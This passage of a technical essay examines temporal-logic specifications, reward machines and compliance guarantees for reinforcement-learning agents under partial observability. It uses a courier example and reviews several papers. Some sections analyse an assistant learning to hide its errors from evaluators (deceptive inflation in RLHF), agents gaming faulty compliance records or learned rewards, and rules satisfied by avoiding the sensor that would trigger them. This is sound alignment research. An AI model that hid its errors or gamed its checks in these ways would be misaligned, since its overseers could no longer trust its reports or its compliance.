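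| Cells per side | Reach the goal once, never enter a trap | Keep returning to the goal, never enter a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.689 | 0.726 |
| 50 | 0.334 | 0.530 |
| 100 | 0.272 | 0.308 |
| 120 | 0.000 | 0.058 |

A robot that keeps returning to the goal has also reached it once, so the best achievable probability in the middle column can't be lower than the one in the right column. Yet the reported probability is lower in every row. On the 50-by-50 grid, the policy that returns to the goal with probability 0.530 would have done much better on the easier task than the policy the planner found for it. Zhou and colleagues explain that the easier formula has a larger automaton (three states against two), so the planner needs more simulations. The figures therefore measure the performance of the policies the planner found and provide little information about the best achievable probabilities.

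Results elsewhere were mixed. In two office buildings where the robot was unsure of its location, it reached one place while avoiding another with probabilities of 0.254 and 0.247, and reached a third place and stayed there with probabilities of 0.707 and 0.464. When a rover had to find a good rock and remain there, the probability was 0.469 on a 4-by-4 grid, 0.455 on a 5-by-5 grid and 0.003 on a 7-by-7 grid. The method still handled products with 43,200 states, and computing the reward and planning each took about three minutes. A user can trust a high probability from the method, but a low one may only mean that the planner should have searched for longer.

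### The courier with a sensor

Neither method includes a task reward, so neither shows what an agent does with its information when violations pay. The courier can. Give it a sensor that reports "alarm" or "clear" before it chooses a route and is right 85 per cent of the time, with or without a hazard. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(\text{hazard}\mid\text{clear})=\frac{0.2\times0.15}{0.71}\approx0.04,\qquad \Pr(\text{hazard}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.2\times0.85}{0.29}\approx0.59.$$

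The sensor reports "clear" on 71 per cent of trips and "alarm" on 29 per cent. The obvious policy is to take the short route only when the sensor reports "clear".

| Policy | Task reward | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the long route | 6 | 1 |
| Take the short route only after "clear" | 8.84 | 0.97 |
| Take it after "clear" and after 41% of alarms | 9.32 | 0.90 |
| Always take the short route | 10 | 0.80 |

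The sensor is valuable because without it, a courier that complied with probability 0.97 could earn only 6.6. But if the user demands compliance with probability 1, the sensor is as useless as the noisy detector was to the shield.

With a threshold of 0.9, the best policy is in the third row. The obvious policy violates the rule on 3 per cent of trips, and the threshold allows 10 per cent, so the optimiser uses the remaining 7 per cent to gain more reward. On 12 per cent of all trips, the courier takes the short route right after an alarm, when a hazard is more likely than not. This policy meets the threshold exactly, but few users who asked for 90 per cent compliance would have wanted it. A user who knew the sensor's reliability could get the obvious policy by calculating the threshold it requires, 0.97.

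A compliance weight $w$ does better here. After "clear", the short route gains 4 and risks $0.042w$, so it is better if $w$ is below about 95. After an alarm it risks $0.586w$, so it is worse if $w$ is above about 6.8. The sensor separates safe trips from dangerous ones well enough that any weight between 6.8 and 95 produces the same policy, which is to take the short route after "clear" and avoid it after an alarm. The designer therefore doesn't need a precise weight. Without the sensor, the courier switched routes at a weight of exactly 20, so guesses of 15 and 25 would have produced opposite behaviour. With it, both guesses produce the same policy.

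### Rules about what the agent believes

One can also forbid the short route whenever the probability of a hazard is above 0.1. This again gives the obvious policy, at any reward. Belief-state queries can express such a rule for the current moment. Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use a logic for whole sequences of beliefs. In inequality LTL (iLTL), a proposition is an inequality about the belief, and the temporal operators work as usual. For example,

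$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(b(\textit{hazard})\le0.1\big)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}\,\big(b(\textit{delivered})\ge0.95\big)$$

requires the courier never to think a hazard more than 10 per cent likely at its own location, and eventually to be almost sure that it has delivered.

The main attraction of the logic is that the agent always knows its own belief, and therefore which of these propositions are true and which state the automaton is in. Wang and colleagues combine the automaton with the beliefs and estimate two values for each action, one for the task reward and one for the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The agent may choose only actions for which that probability is 1, and it maximises reward among them. The restriction does not apply to occasional random exploration during training.

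The paper reports no experiments, and its proof that the learning algorithm converges has two problems. Wang and colleagues assume that the transition and observation probabilities are unknown, but the agent needs both to update its belief. They also treat the satisfaction value as a convex, piecewise linear function of the belief. This is correct for expected rewards in ordinary POMDPs, but under the rule above the value can drop from 1 to 0 as soon as the belief in a hazard passes 0.1, and a convex function can't have such a drop in the interior of its domain.

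Xuan and Wang (2025), in *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives*, limit the logic to co-safe formulas, which a finite run can satisfy permanently. They turn the task into reaching an accepting automaton state and plan with a tree search that converges in probability to the optimal policy. They demonstrate the method on a drone that must gather information.

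A rule about beliefs limits the risk at each moment, and these risks can add up. If the courier makes ten independent trips by the short route, each after a "clear" reading, the probability it assigns to a hazard never exceeds 4 per cent, but the probability that it crosses at least one is about 35 per cent. A user who wants to limit the risk over the whole working day would need a rule about the probability that the automaton is already in "violated", because that probability grows with every such trip.

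### Learning what to remember

Planning with beliefs requires a model. Without one, an agent has to work out which past observations matter. If the courier hears the alarm at the depot but chooses its route at a junction further on, it has to remember the alarm until it gets there.

*Learning Reward Machines* (2021) uses reward machines for this purpose, but the agent learns the machine from experience instead of receiving it from the user. In the courier's case, a machine with the states "alarm" and "clear" would be enough. According to the abstract, the algorithm searches for a machine that splits the problem into parts the agent can solve without further memory, so that the combined solutions are optimal for the whole task. On three problems with hidden states, the method clearly outperformed three standard deep learning algorithms.

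The learned machine records what helps the agent earn reward. Unlike a machine built from a formula, it doesn't check whether the agent follows a rule. If the reward never depends on crossing a hazard, training gives the agent no incentive to remember the alarm. A designer who wants compliance would still have to supply the rule and a way to detect violations during training.

### Where "no guarantee" holds

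Bramblett and Srivastava object that rewards and thresholds "do not guarantee compliance". They are right about single runs whenever the agent is allowed some risk. They are also right about rewards computed as if the agent could see the full state, since a solver can report a value of 1 for a policy that always fails. No method can always determine whether a given threshold is achievable.

But finding the best policy is a different problem from checking an existing one. For a finite-state controller in a known POMDP, the satisfaction probability can be computed exactly, whether the designer used rewards, thresholds or guesswork to build the controller. Kalagarla and colleagues' algorithm has an error bound, though a loose one, and a user can measure how often the resulting policies comply. Zhou and colleagues' method is a more direct counterexample to the complaint, because it rewards the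 agent for compliance and the reward is a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. When that bound is 1, the guarantee is as strong as a shield's. However, the method maximises only compliance, so it is not yet a counterexample for agents that also earn a task reward.

Bramblett and Srivastava's rules also have this problem. The courier that takes the short route only after "clear" follows its belief rule on every trip but still crosses a hazard on 3 per cent of them.

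## Whether a satisfied formula means the user got what they wanted

A compliance guarantee covers the formula as written, evaluated on the propositions a detector reports. If the detector misses violations or the formula leaves something out, the agent can comply with probability 1 and still do what the user wanted to prevent.

Suppose the delivery company can't observe hazards itself. It records a violation only when the courier takes the short route after its sensor has raised an alarm, and the courier decides whether to scan at all. With the sensor from the previous section, the policies compare as follows:

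| Policy | Task reward | Recorded compliance | True compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never scan, take the short route | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| Scan, take the short route only after "clear" | 8.84 | 100% | 97% |
| Scan, take the short route regardless | 10 | 71% | 80% |
| Take the long route | 6 | 100% | 100% |

A courier that never scans has the same perfect record as one that obeys every alarm, and it earns more. If the company applies its rule to the record, it will therefore prefer the courier that never scans under any compliance weight, any threshold, and even strict priority for the rule. The third policy, which scans but ignores alarms, crosses as many hazards as the policy that never scans, and its record is worse only because the sensor was on.

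The company could require a scan before every choice of route. Ignoring an alarm would then gain the courier 4 and add one recorded violation, so any compliance weight above 4 would make it heed the alarms. Or the company could count each unscanned trip by the short route as 0.8 of a compliant trip, which is its true probability of compliance. Both repairs are easy, but the company has no reason to look for the problem while its records show 100 per cent compliance.

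### Agents that have to guess their labels

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study agents that follow a reward machine without access to the true labels. The agent has only a fallible detector, such as a sensor, a trained classifier or a general-purpose vision model. They prove that this problem is a POMDP whose hidden state pairs an environment state with a machine state. The choice of detector doesn't change which policy is best, because a detector only processes history the agent already has, but a good detector can make the best policy much easier to learn.

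They also ask whether seeing the true labels would change the agent's behavior. In an MDP it would not, because each label is a fixed function of the state, the action and the next state, all of which the agent already observes. In a POMDP, seeing them can change its behavior.

The running example is a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. The robot always knows its position and the gold is always in the same four cells, so the best policy is to dig in one of those cells and go to the depot, whether or not a label confirms that it found gold. If the gold moved between episodes, the label would matter. A robot that saw the label "gold" after its first dig could go straight to the depot, while a robot without the label might do better to dig in several places first. The result for MDPs concerns only the best policy, and the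 robot still has to learn from its rewards which cells contain gold.

Li and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the machine state:

- *Naive* treats the detector's yes-or-no output as correct and moves the machine accordingly.
- *Independent Belief Updating* (IBU) keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it with the detector's probabilities.
- *Temporal Dependency Modelling* (TDM) trains a model to predict the machine state directly from the whole history.

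Most of the systems in the earlier sections use the Naive method, including Tuli and colleagues' agent with its learned belief graph. One wrong label puts the machine in the wrong state, and the error carries over to every later step.

IBU looks like the obvious remedy. If $M(\sigma)$ is the detector's current probability for the set of labels $\sigma$, the new probability of machine state $u$ is

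$$\tilde u_t(u)=\sum_{u',\,\sigma}\mathbb{1}[\delta_u(u',\sigma)=u]\;\tilde u_{t-1}(u')\;M(\sigma).$$

The sum runs over every combination of an old machine state and a set of labels that leads to $u$. This update treats the detector's errors at different steps as independent, and they often are not. Suppose the detector gives a cell a 0.3 probability of containing gold. IBU puts the probability that the robot has gold at 0.3 after one dig there, 0.51 after two and 0.97 after ten, although digging again in the same cell provides no new evidence. A courier with a dirty sensor lens could make the same mistake. If it treated its readings as independent, a second "clear" reading would lower its belief in a hazard from 4 per cent to below 1 per cent, even if the dirt had caused both readings.

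TDM can learn that such errors are correlated. It is also the only one of the three methods that can recover the correct probabilities in every POMDP, given an ideal detector.

Li and colleagues tested the methods in the gold mine and in three larger environments, two with camera images and one with a simulated robot car. In the larger environments, they trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with correct labels. TDM learned about as fast as an agent with access to the true labels and performed about as well by the end of training. A standard deep learning agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of the environments.

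The failures of the other two methods are more instructive. In one environment, the agent drives along a road with a traffic light to collect a package, and it receives a penalty some time after running a red light. Its only camera faces forward. The Naive agent often reversed through the intersection, where it couldn't see the light, so its estimate of the machine state did not reflect the uncertainty about whether it had run a red. In another environment, a cleaning robot has to make sure that three kitchen chores are done, some of which might be done already. The IBU agent often stayed in the foyer, where each step slightly raised its estimate that the chores were done, until it was nearly certain of this without ever having entered the kitchen.

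Both agents resemble the courier that never scans, but Li and colleagues based the rewards during training on the true labels, so reversing through a red light reduced the agent's reward. The company in the courier example computes the reward from the faulty record. TDM would not help there, because a courier with a perfect estimate of its own violations would still get more reward by not scanning. TDM therefore addresses errors in what the agent knows about its progress, and Li and colleagues leave errors in the reward for future work.

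An agent can also learn the reward machine from noisy labels. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, weight each recorded history by how certain its labels are. A logic-based learner then looks for a simple machine that explains as many of the reliable histories as possible. Whenever the current machine probably gets one of the agent's new histories wrong, the learner builds a new machine. The agents did about as well as agents with handcrafted machines. In their model, however, the agent observes whether it has reached the goal or failed for good through a signal that doesn't pass through the noisy detector.

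### Learning labels from a few examples

When no true reward is available, the agent has to compute its own. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to recognise each proposition, such as "the red box is in the left drawer", from a fixed set of recorded runs in which every step is correctly labelled. The user then writes a reward machine from these propositions, and the agent practises on its own, using the network's labels to calculate its rewards.

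Propositions such as "the robot has lifted the box" are almost never true while a robot moves at random, so the reward machine alone provides little guidance. The method also learns how close the agent is to making each proposition true or false. It combines these estimates using the arithmetic of graded satisfaction and uses the result as a potential for reward shaping.

The test environments were a grid of coloured shapes, with 5,000 recorded runs of random behaviour, and a simulated robot arm with drawers and boxes, with 350 runs that a person had steered. Li and colleagues computed the final scores from the true labels, which the agent never saw while practising. One of the comparison methods learned the reward for each whole task directly from the same recordings, without separate propositions. These are some of the average scores, where 1 is the maximum:

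| Task | Learned propositions | Learned whole reward |
|---|---|---|
| Visit red, blue and green in order, and always avoid triangles | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Visit all six objects, red before blue before green | 0.94 | 0 |
| Lift the red, blue and green boxes in order | 1.00 | 0 |
| Uncover the green box if a drawer hides it, then lift it | 0.61 | 0 |

On the robot-arm tasks, the agents trained on a fully learned reward scored highly on that reward but close to zero on the true one, because they had found behaviour that the learned reward overvalued. The recordings contained many examples of a robot lifting one box but no runs with more than one box, so they contained no example of success on the third task. A formula therefore made it easier to learn from few examples, because the network had to recognise only the formula's parts.

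The recordings contained hardly any successful runs of the six-object task and none of the three-box task, so the zero scores on those tasks don't show how a reward trained on plenty of successes would compare. But on the green-box task, the recorded runs averaged 0.22 out of 1, and the agents whose whole reward was learned still scored 0. A handwritten program produced the labels in the recordings, so they were all correct. More examples would not help the courier's company, since a network can't learn to detect a hazard that leaves no trace in its input. A formula defines precisely how its propositions combine, but the examples determine what a proposition such as "lifted" means. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous propositions remain a problem.

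### Feedback from people who see only part of a run

Human evaluators are detectors too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of runs, an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices, and the agent learns to maximise it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when the evaluators see only part of each run. If $G(\vec s)$ is the true return of a run $\vec s$ and the evaluator sees $\vec o$, the evaluator judges the run by

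$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\mathbb{E}_{\vec s'\sim B(\cdot\mid\vec o)}\big[G(\vec s')\big],$$

where $B$ is the evaluator's belief about what really happened. They prove that when the run determines what the evaluator sees, RLHF with unlimited comparisons rewards the agent for maximising $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$. In their introductory example, an assistant installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. If the user takes silence as a sign of success, the assistant learns to hide its errors.

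The courier's manager could make the same mistake. Suppose the manager values a compliant trip at 30 on top of the task reward, sees only the route and any alarm, and assumes the sensor is always on. A short-route trip with no alarm then looks about 96 per cent likely to be compliant.

| Policy | True value | Value as the manager sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Never scan, take the short route | 34.0 | 38.7 |
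| Scan, take the short route only after "clear" | 37.9 | 37.9 |

The manager judges the careful courier correctly but overrates the careless one by 4.7, which reverses the ranking. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent's behaviour makes the evaluator overestimate it more than the evaluator overestimates the best policy. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

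The opposite error, overjustification, occurs when an agent gives up real value to look better. A courier that could see the short route was clear might still take the long one because the manager couldn't confirm this. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy RLHF favours is worse than the best one, that policy must show at least one of the two errors.

An evaluator who knew that the sensor was off would correctly value the first policy at 34. If a designer knows how the evaluators form their beliefs, an algorithm can account for this. In some cases the comparisons then determine the true return up to a constant. In others, several return functions fit the comparisons equally well, and choosing the wrong one can lead to very bad results.

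### Writing and reading temporal logic

Even with perfect labels, the formula has to express what the user meant. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study of LTL reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

The researchers first collected questions and typical errors from 90 students in a logic course. In three later rounds, participants translated English sentences into LTL and LTL formulas into English. The sentences described a panel with three lights or, in the last round, a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight.

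| Participants | Wrong, English to LTL | Wrong, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

Users who write their own rules have to do the harder of the two tasks. Some of the trouble came from ambiguous English. In 18 answers, students in the first of these groups read a sentence in a reasonable way that the question's writers had not intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" could mean that the light has to be off first.

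The most common error in writing was to leave out "always". A user who did this with the courier's rule would write

$$\neg\textit{hazard}\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}\,\textit{delivered},$$

which forbids a hazard only at step 0, when the courier is still at the depot. Both routes satisfy this formula with probability 1. A planner could prove that the short route complies, and the courier would cross a hazard on one trip in five.

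About half of the 57 students also forgot that "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" requires $\psi$ to happen eventually. This error can undermine a safety rule. Someone who wants a robot to stay out of a room until it has permission might write $\neg\textit{enter}\;\mathbf{U}\;\textit{permission}$. If permission never comes, the formula is false whatever the robot does, so a reward for satisfying it gives the robot no reason to stay out.

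Experts also make mistakes. Greenman and colleagues describe $(\mathbf{G}\,\textit{red})\;\mathbf{U}\;(\neg\textit{red})$, a common wrong answer, as unsatisfiable. But under the standard definition, a run satisfies it if the red light is off at the first step, because the left side of "until" then doesn't have to hold at all.

Translating a formula correctly doesn't ensure that a reader can foresee what it permits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that compares measured quantities with limits and puts time bounds on the operators. Each of their 62 participants judged 30 cases. In each case, they saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification for the blue team, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some satisfying plan could lose, or no plan could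 satisfy it.

Participants got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards approval, usually recognising valid specifications and usually missing those that allowed the blue team to lose, which are the ones a safety check is supposed to catch.

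People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. It made no significant difference whether participants saw the formula, a version in indented English or a decision tree, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable and found that none had tested that claim on people other than its authors.

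In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results by having people work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications, and this time they could answer only "valid" or "invalid". One group just answered. The other two had to draw three winning paths before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". One of these two groups was also told whether its paths satisfied the specification.

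Accuracy was 65 per cent overall, and the groups didn't differ significantly. This is hard to compare with the earlier 45 per cent, because the number of possible answers had changed and the specifications were longer. The scoring also put the group with feedback at a disadvantage, because anyone who failed three times to draw a suitable path could give up and guess, and the guess counted as wrong even if it was right.

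These tasks were harder than reading the courier's rule, because the specifications in the follow-up had between 43 and 97 symbols and three winning paths don't prove that every path wins. But a user who wants to know whether a formula captures a goal also has to work out whether all the behaviour it allows achieves that goal.

### Translation by a language model

A user could have a language model write the specification. In an extension of *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 translate English descriptions of their grid tasks into reward machines without any examples from the environment. They say only that such translation works "in some cases", and the tasks used five propositions whose names and meanings were already fixed.

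Newer models would probably handle longer descriptions, and a model that rarely omitted an "always" would be more reliable than the students. But somebody still has to check the translation, and Siu and colleagues' participants did badly at a similar task, even with the specification in English. Even a correct translation would leave out whatever the user forgot to mention.

### Formulas that permit too much

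Some formulas are satisfied because the situation they cover never arises. Vardi's example $\mathbf{G}(\textit{request}\to\mathbf{F}\,\textit{grant})$ holds on every run without a request, so an agent that can disconnect the doorbell never has to answer the door. For the courier, a sensible-looking rule would be

$$\mathbf{G}(\textit{alarm}\to\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{short}),$$

A courier that never scans satisfies the formula "after an alarm, never take the short route" on every trip, because no alarms occur. The labels record this correctly, so the fault is in the formula.

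A designer can test for this by computing how often the condition on the left occurs under the trained policy. If the probability of an alarm is 0, compliance with the rule is no evidence of how the courier would respond to one. Adding $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{scan}$ doesn't fix the rule, because the courier could deliver first and scan afterwards. The formula would have to require the courier to scan before taking the short route.

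Other formulas omit something the user takes for granted. The courier's original rule doesn't cover what the courier drives through on the way. Suppose a third route crosses a school playground, has a task reward of 9, and contains nothing the detector would register as a hazard. This route satisfies the formula with probability 1. A shield allows it, and an agent that gives the rule strict priority chooses it over the long route because it earns more. Even the stronger enforcement methods don't protect the children, because crossing the playground doesn't violate the rule. The task reward makes such omissions worse. An agent that only had to comply might take the long route by chance, but one that also maximises reward will find the playground route if it explores enough.

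### Can a fixed specification be enough?

A user who discovers the playground can add it to the formula. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that repairs to a fixed specification cannot be enough for highly capable, autonomous AI systems. The argument concerns any fixed formal statement of values and combines three problems from philosophy:

- Facts about what people choose don't establish what ought to happen.
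- Human values such as liberty and equality conflict, and no common scale ranks them.
- A capable system changes the world in which it operates, so that concepts in its specification no longer mean what they did.

Each problem has partial remedies, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. For example, a designer can keep several objectives separate instead of adding them up, but the agent still has to choose one policy, and that choice needs a weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision. Spizzirri argues only that the known remedies fail together, and doesn't claim to prove that no fixed specification could work.

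The three problems don't apply equally to an LTL formula. The gap between facts and norms affects systems that infer values from behaviour, but a company that writes "never enter the hazard" has stated a norm directly. The conflict between values arises whenever somebody picks a compliance threshold. However, a courier's rule is not meant to represent everything people care about, and the company can say openly how much risk it accepts.

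The third problem is more serious and affects the propositions more than the operators. In one of Spizzirri's examples, an assistant must get consent before important actions. At first, "consent" means that the user has approved. Later the assistant becomes part of the user's life, and the user approves actions out of trust that the assistant's training has cultivated. The formula $\mathbf{G}(\textit{act}\to\textit{approved})$ remains true throughout, and the detector for "approved" still works as designed, but approval no longer protects the user.

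Spizzirri objects only to specifications that nobody revises any more, and accepts that fixed ones are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor from outside. A warehouse robot or a courier on known streets fits that description fairly well. The argument counts against treating a satisfied formula as proof that a general-purpose agent shares its user's values, but it gives little reason to avoid LTL for narrower jobs.

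Defenders of formal specifications can reply that a formula is easy to revise because people can inspect it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which translates dangerous traffic situations into STL, describes a tool that helps users do this. The user writes a formula, the tool produces examples of what it means, and the user often finds that the formula doesn't match the intention and revises it. Even the paper's authors, who have backgrounds in logic, found the tool helpful, though this is their experience and not the result of a controlled test.

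The human studies count against the simple version of this reply. People who inspect a specification tend to approve it, and in Hurley and colleagues' study, having them construct examples themselves didn't help. But a program can search for examples instead. For the formula with the missing "always", it could look for a run that satisfies the formula and contains a hazard, and a user who saw the courier cross one would know that something was wrong. There is no comparable way to find out which runs are accepted by a reward hidden in the weights of a neural network. Siu and colleagues recommend showing users examples alongside the formula, and they want researchers to test such aids before calling specifications interpretable. The search works only for outcomes the designer has a proposition for. If no proposition covers the playground, the example will look like an ordinary delivery.

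For the rest, the company has to observe what really happens, using a method the courier doesn't control. If the courier never scans, inspectors who follow 20 randomly chosen trips will catch at least one violation with probability 0.99. If it heeds its alarms and breaks the rule on 3 per cent of trips, they need to follow about 100 to catch at least one violation with probability 0.95.
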